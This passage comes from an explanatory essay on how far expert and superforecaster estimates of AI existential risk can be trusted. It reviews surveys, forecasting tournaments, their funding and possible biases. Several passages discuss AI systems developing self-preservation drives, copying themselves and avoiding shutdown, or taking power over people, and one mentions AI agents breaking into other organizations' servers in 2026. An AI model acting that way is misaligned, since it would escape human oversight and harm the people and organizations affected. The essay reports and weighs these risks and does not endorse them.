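Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and wanted funding for research that would assess each risk properly. Grace largely agrees. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and says that more dedicated analysis would often be a better response to them than acting on the exact numbers. But she argues that even rough guesses are enough to disprove the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. She adds that governments act on somebody's guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down.

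Margaret Mitchell, by then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected to the choice of researchers because AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. The venues it added in 2023 made little difference to the results. That does little to answer her objection, because those venues publish mostly technical work, and people who study discrimination might have quite different worries.

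Mitchell ignored her own invitation to the survey, as she generally does with unsolicited requests for work, and she suspected that busy, senior people would be underrepresented. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were in fact only 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. But 59% of those who did reply gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same as the 58% of all respondents.

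Other critics pointed to the research's funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for it, and AI Impacts has also received grants from Effective Altruism Funds. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied effective altruists' campaigns about AI, said more people were having second thoughts about letting the movement "set the agenda for the AI industry" and its regulation.

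Grace told Scientific American that this criticism was hard to head off. "I guess I could probably denounce EA or something," she said. She pointed out that she had written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to cause human extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think. In the FAQ she adds that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money went to the respondents, and she thinks it would be weird to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias on purpose.

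Money may be easy to find because the funders already like the questions, so easy funding is not very reassuring. The better defense is that AI Impacts registered its analysis in advance and published its anonymized data, so critics can check the results. Some of those results, such as the fall in the mean risk estimate after 2022, would have disappointed a funder who wanted alarming results.

Even when a team publishes its data, its funders or its own views may have influenced which questions it asked. AI Impacts, which received money from people who worry about existential risk, asked about that risk in four ways. O'Donovan and colleagues, who think the subject gets too much attention, complained that asking for probabilities hides the diversity of researchers' opinions, and instead asked each respondent for one worry.

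## Whose judgment about AI risk should count?

Even if every AI researcher answered a survey and nobody misread it, the results would show only what researchers believe about the risk, not whether they are right. That depends on whether building AI makes people good judges of its dangers.

Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe requires judging how capable AI will become, whether it will pursue goals that nobody intended, and how well governments and companies will respond. AI researchers have an advantage in judging the risk of unintended goals because they see training go wrong at work, but their jobs teach them very little about how governments behave in a crisis. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not forecasting, and note that subject-matter experts have often forecast poorly. They still think AI researchers are among the people best placed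 to make an educated guess.

Most AI researchers specialize in something other than safety. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares them to software developers, who aren't necessarily experts in cybersecurity. Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, so he has a motive to discount colleagues who are less worried. But his argument also applies to colleagues who share his fears, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are experts on neural networks rather than on what societies will do with them.

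### Do researchers know the argument?

Severin Field surveyed researchers on what they knew as well as what they believed. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) answered. They rated nine statements based on common objections in Vael Gates's interviews and said how well they knew eight technical terms.

Their answers fell into two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. In the first, people who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. In the second view, AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control if it becomes advanced enough.

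In the sample, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, while 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge. Since 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, at least some of the people who see AI as a tool must think so too.

Many respondents didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and a third had at most heard of the alignment problem. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) Some of this is ordinary specialization, since 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning courses. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives, though most were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental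 convergence", which names the argument that predicts them.

Respondents who knew the terms tended to be more worried. One term was "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew it at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. The 15% is only about four people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

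The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in answers that differences in familiarity account for, about 5%. The correlation is weak, though Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong.

Field suggests that some skepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. That may be true, but the correlation would look the same if the worry came first, because worried people read about what worries them. Someone who hears the argument once and finds it silly is also unlikely to learn its terminology. Grace and colleagues give a similar warning about their own finding that researchers who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates of the risk.

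Recruitment could also produce such a correlation. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field carried out the project. In an invented example, 18 of 90 ordinary researchers know the term "instrumental convergence", and half of those who know it are worried, as are half of those who don't. Ten safety researchers then join the sample, all of whom know the term and are worried. Now 19 of the 28 people who know the term (68%) are worried, compared with 50% of those who don't, even though learning the term hasn't changed anybody's mind.

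An experiment can separate these explanations, and Field ran a small one. Respondents read one of four passages, chosen at random:

- Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem
- a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies
- a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk

Their opinions barely moved, and none of the passages had a statistically significant effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A conversation may work better, as it seemed to in Gates's interviews.

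### Do good forecasters agree with the experts?

If AI researchers aren't trained forecasters, we could ask people who are good at forecasting. A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, usually about politics and economics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity. It paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and predicted each other's answers well.

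Grace and colleagues report that the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The experts' figure is imprecise because there were few of them, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 10%.

The superforecasters' estimate is low, but it is about five times their estimate for extinction from nuclear war, which was 0.074%.

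The experts were not a random sample of their fields. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the discussion below it, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

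Few people on either side changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading each other.

### What did they disagree about?

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and more time. It recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in effective altruism had recommended the concerned experts. For eight weeks the two groups read, argued online and talked on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned expert spent 31.

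The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned experts' fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion explains only part of this small change. Three of the six concerned experts who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

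Each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Even if the researchers in Field's sample were unfamiliar with the case for concern, these skeptics knew it and still rejected it.

The two groups agreed that AI would become very capable. The median forecast in each group was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about how soon AI would then go far beyond human ability in everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned experts and 2450 among the skeptics.

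The groups also started from different assumptions. The skeptics thought the world usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction is unlikely. The concerned experts thought the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as it was for large mammals on most continents. Both are true of the past, and it isn't obvious which is the better guide to AI. The skeptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and Joseph Carlsmith's six-step case is an argument of this kind.

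Some of the gap comes from how the project defined an existential catastrophe. The definition covered only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than one million people or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI holds all the power and keeps billions of people as pets would not count.

The institute asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Here the groups nearly agreed, with the skeptics giving a median of 30% and the concerned experts 40%. One participant on the skeptical side wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The skeptics doubt that there will be a catastrophe this century, but the views of most of them give little support to the claim that AI is nothing to worry about.

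Participants also looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and might bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether METR, the nonprofit evaluator, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The skeptics said real demonstrations of this kind would affect them more than theory. The AI agents that broke into other organizations' servers in 2026 are closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, though breaking into a server falls far short of surviving without a developer.

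### What do experts expect in 2026?

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of more than 300 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, as well as 60 superforecasters and a sample of the US public. It defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

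The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. It also answered on the assumption that progress by 2030 would be slow, leaving AI a capable assistant, or rapid, making it a match for the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median answers come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026):

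| Assumption about progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 5% in the middle row happens to equal the usual median in the AI Impacts surveys, but it refers to a different event. Killing a tenth of humanity is easier than killing everyone, so the estimate should be higher than an estimate for extinction. But it excludes a takeover in which few people die.

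Smaller disasters seemed much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, so superforecasters don't give low probabilities to every bad outcome. The public gave 35%.

The same experts were fairly hopeful about AI overall, with 57.5% expecting it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists a ten-year increase in life expectancy among the possible benefits of rapid progress.

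People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, before a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, 59 attendees estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The question covered every cause, not just AI, and one respondent thought disempowerment quite likely but put extinction below 10%.

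This group is highly selected. People who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it, and the organizers chose whom to invite, so we can't infer from the 25% what a neutral expert would conclude. But the answers ranged from 5% to 95%, which shows that even people who have made a career of reducing the risk disagree enormously about how bad it is.

### How good have the forecasts been?

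Some of the tournament's questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 of them, including four about AI benchmarks and competitions. It looked up how much probability each group had given to what actually happened:

| Test of AI | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
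| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Both groups overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide and making hydrogen from renewable electricity, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Taken individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a simple prediction that nothing would change.

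AI researchers made similar mistakes. In a 2023 survey, they forecast that AI would write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it produced publishable theorems, which put the theorems in the 2040s or later. The survey's milestone required AI to work without human help, and the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved a mathematician, but the researchers were clearly wrong about how hard mathematics would be for AI.

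The expert panel did a little better. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less. AI did so the following year. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed.

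Other forecasts erred in the opposite direction, including some by people who are worried about AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among the five predictions it has settled. Hinton thought radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, and Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most publicized predictions, which are probably worse than average, so this isn't the whole field's error rate. Still, we can't tell from AI researchers' past errors in which direction they will err next.

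### Do mistakes about capability matter for risk?

If AI becomes capable sooner than experts expected, any danger from it probably comes sooner too, leaving less time to prepare. The panel's estimates reflect this, with a median chance of a catastrophe by 2100 that is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. But an expert with the panel's median views who became certain of rapid progress would only go from 5% to 10%, which is still far below 50%.

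The rest of the estimate depends on things a mathematics benchmark doesn't measure. A model can solve Olympiad problems without seeking power, and a researcher who was surprised by its mathematical ability may still be right about its goals. The concerned group in the 2023 project even said they would worry less if AI progressed for years without acquiring dangerous abilities such as copying itself.

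The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled short-run questions and their views on long-term risks. If the most accurate forecasters had agreed about the long run, we could have given their estimates more weight, but they were not noticeably more or less worried than the others.

The superforecasters' particular difficulty forecasting AI is still a reason to trust their 0.38% a bit less, though it is hard to say how much. The skeptics of 2023, most of them superforecasters, already expected very capable AI this century, so correcting their timelines would leave most of their disagreement with the concerned group in place.

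AI models now make such forecasts too. On September 10, 2026, four leading models gave a median probability of 6% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, three times the human experts' figure, and 12.3% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Their 2050 forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that we need to learn how their accuracy declines on other kinds. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050 is a very different kind of question from the traditional ones. The models also learned from what people have written about AI risk, so their forecasts aren't really independent of human opinion.

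### Who has a reason to be biased?

Safety researchers have an obvious bias. They mostly chose the work because they were already worried, their friends often share the worry, and their salaries depend on other people taking it seriously. The summit survey contains a little evidence against the cruder charge that they exaggerate the risk to raise money for their work. Only 15% of respondents picked technical AI safety research as one of the areas that most needed significantly more resources, and on average they leaned slightly toward spending less on the danger of a misaligned AI taking over. People trying to raise money for that work would probably have answered differently.

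Staff at AI companies have a financial reason to think their products are safe, and those who own shares have a larger one. They may also enjoy believing that their work is the most important in history, which would push them toward dramatic forecasts, good or bad. Neither motive seems to have much effect on survey answers. Grace and colleagues found the same median risk estimate in industry and in universities. In the first three rounds of the expert panel, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts made similar forecasts about AI. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between those groups showed a statistically significant difference, not far from the roughly 20 expected by chance.

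In Field's sample, the big difference was between safety researchers and everybody else. Respondents rated their agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks on a five-point scale. Industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27, and safety researchers 1.57. Safety researchers may have scored lower because they know more about the subject or because of who goes into the field, and we can't tell which from the averages.

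Skeptics have interests too. Yann LeCun's company benefits if he persuades investors that language models are the wrong approach to human-level AI. Ben Goertzel, another critic of the warnings, has spent years trying to build AGI. University researchers may resent a topic that takes attention and grants from their own, and several people on both sides have books to sell.

Effective altruist money has influenced the evidence as well as the opinions. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the AI Impacts surveys. It also had a say in who took part in the 2023 project, which is a good reason not to treat the concerned experts' 20% as typical of AI experts. But the project also published the skeptics' 0.12% and reported that two months of discussion had hardly changed it, results that a funder hoping to spread alarm would not have wanted.

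A determined reader could use these objections to dismiss everyone, saying that people inside the AI industry or the safety field are biased and that people outside them don't understand the technology. That reader would have nobody left to listen to and would probably keep the opinion they started with. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism, makes a similar point about predicting when AGI will arrive, finding "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses".

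An expert's opinion about AI risk deserves more weight when it goes against the expert's own interests. An AI company employee who calls the company's product dangerous is speaking against a financial interest, so the warning should count for more than the same words from someone raising money for safety research. A safety researcher who thinks the risk is small deserves extra attention for the same reason. Motives matter less when somebody gives an argument that others can check. LeCun says his designs are easier to control, for example, and other engineers can test that without knowing who invested in the designs.

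The superforecasters probably had the least at stake. Most had no career in AI, and few had ties to effective altruism. They also underestimated future AI capabilities more than any other group did.
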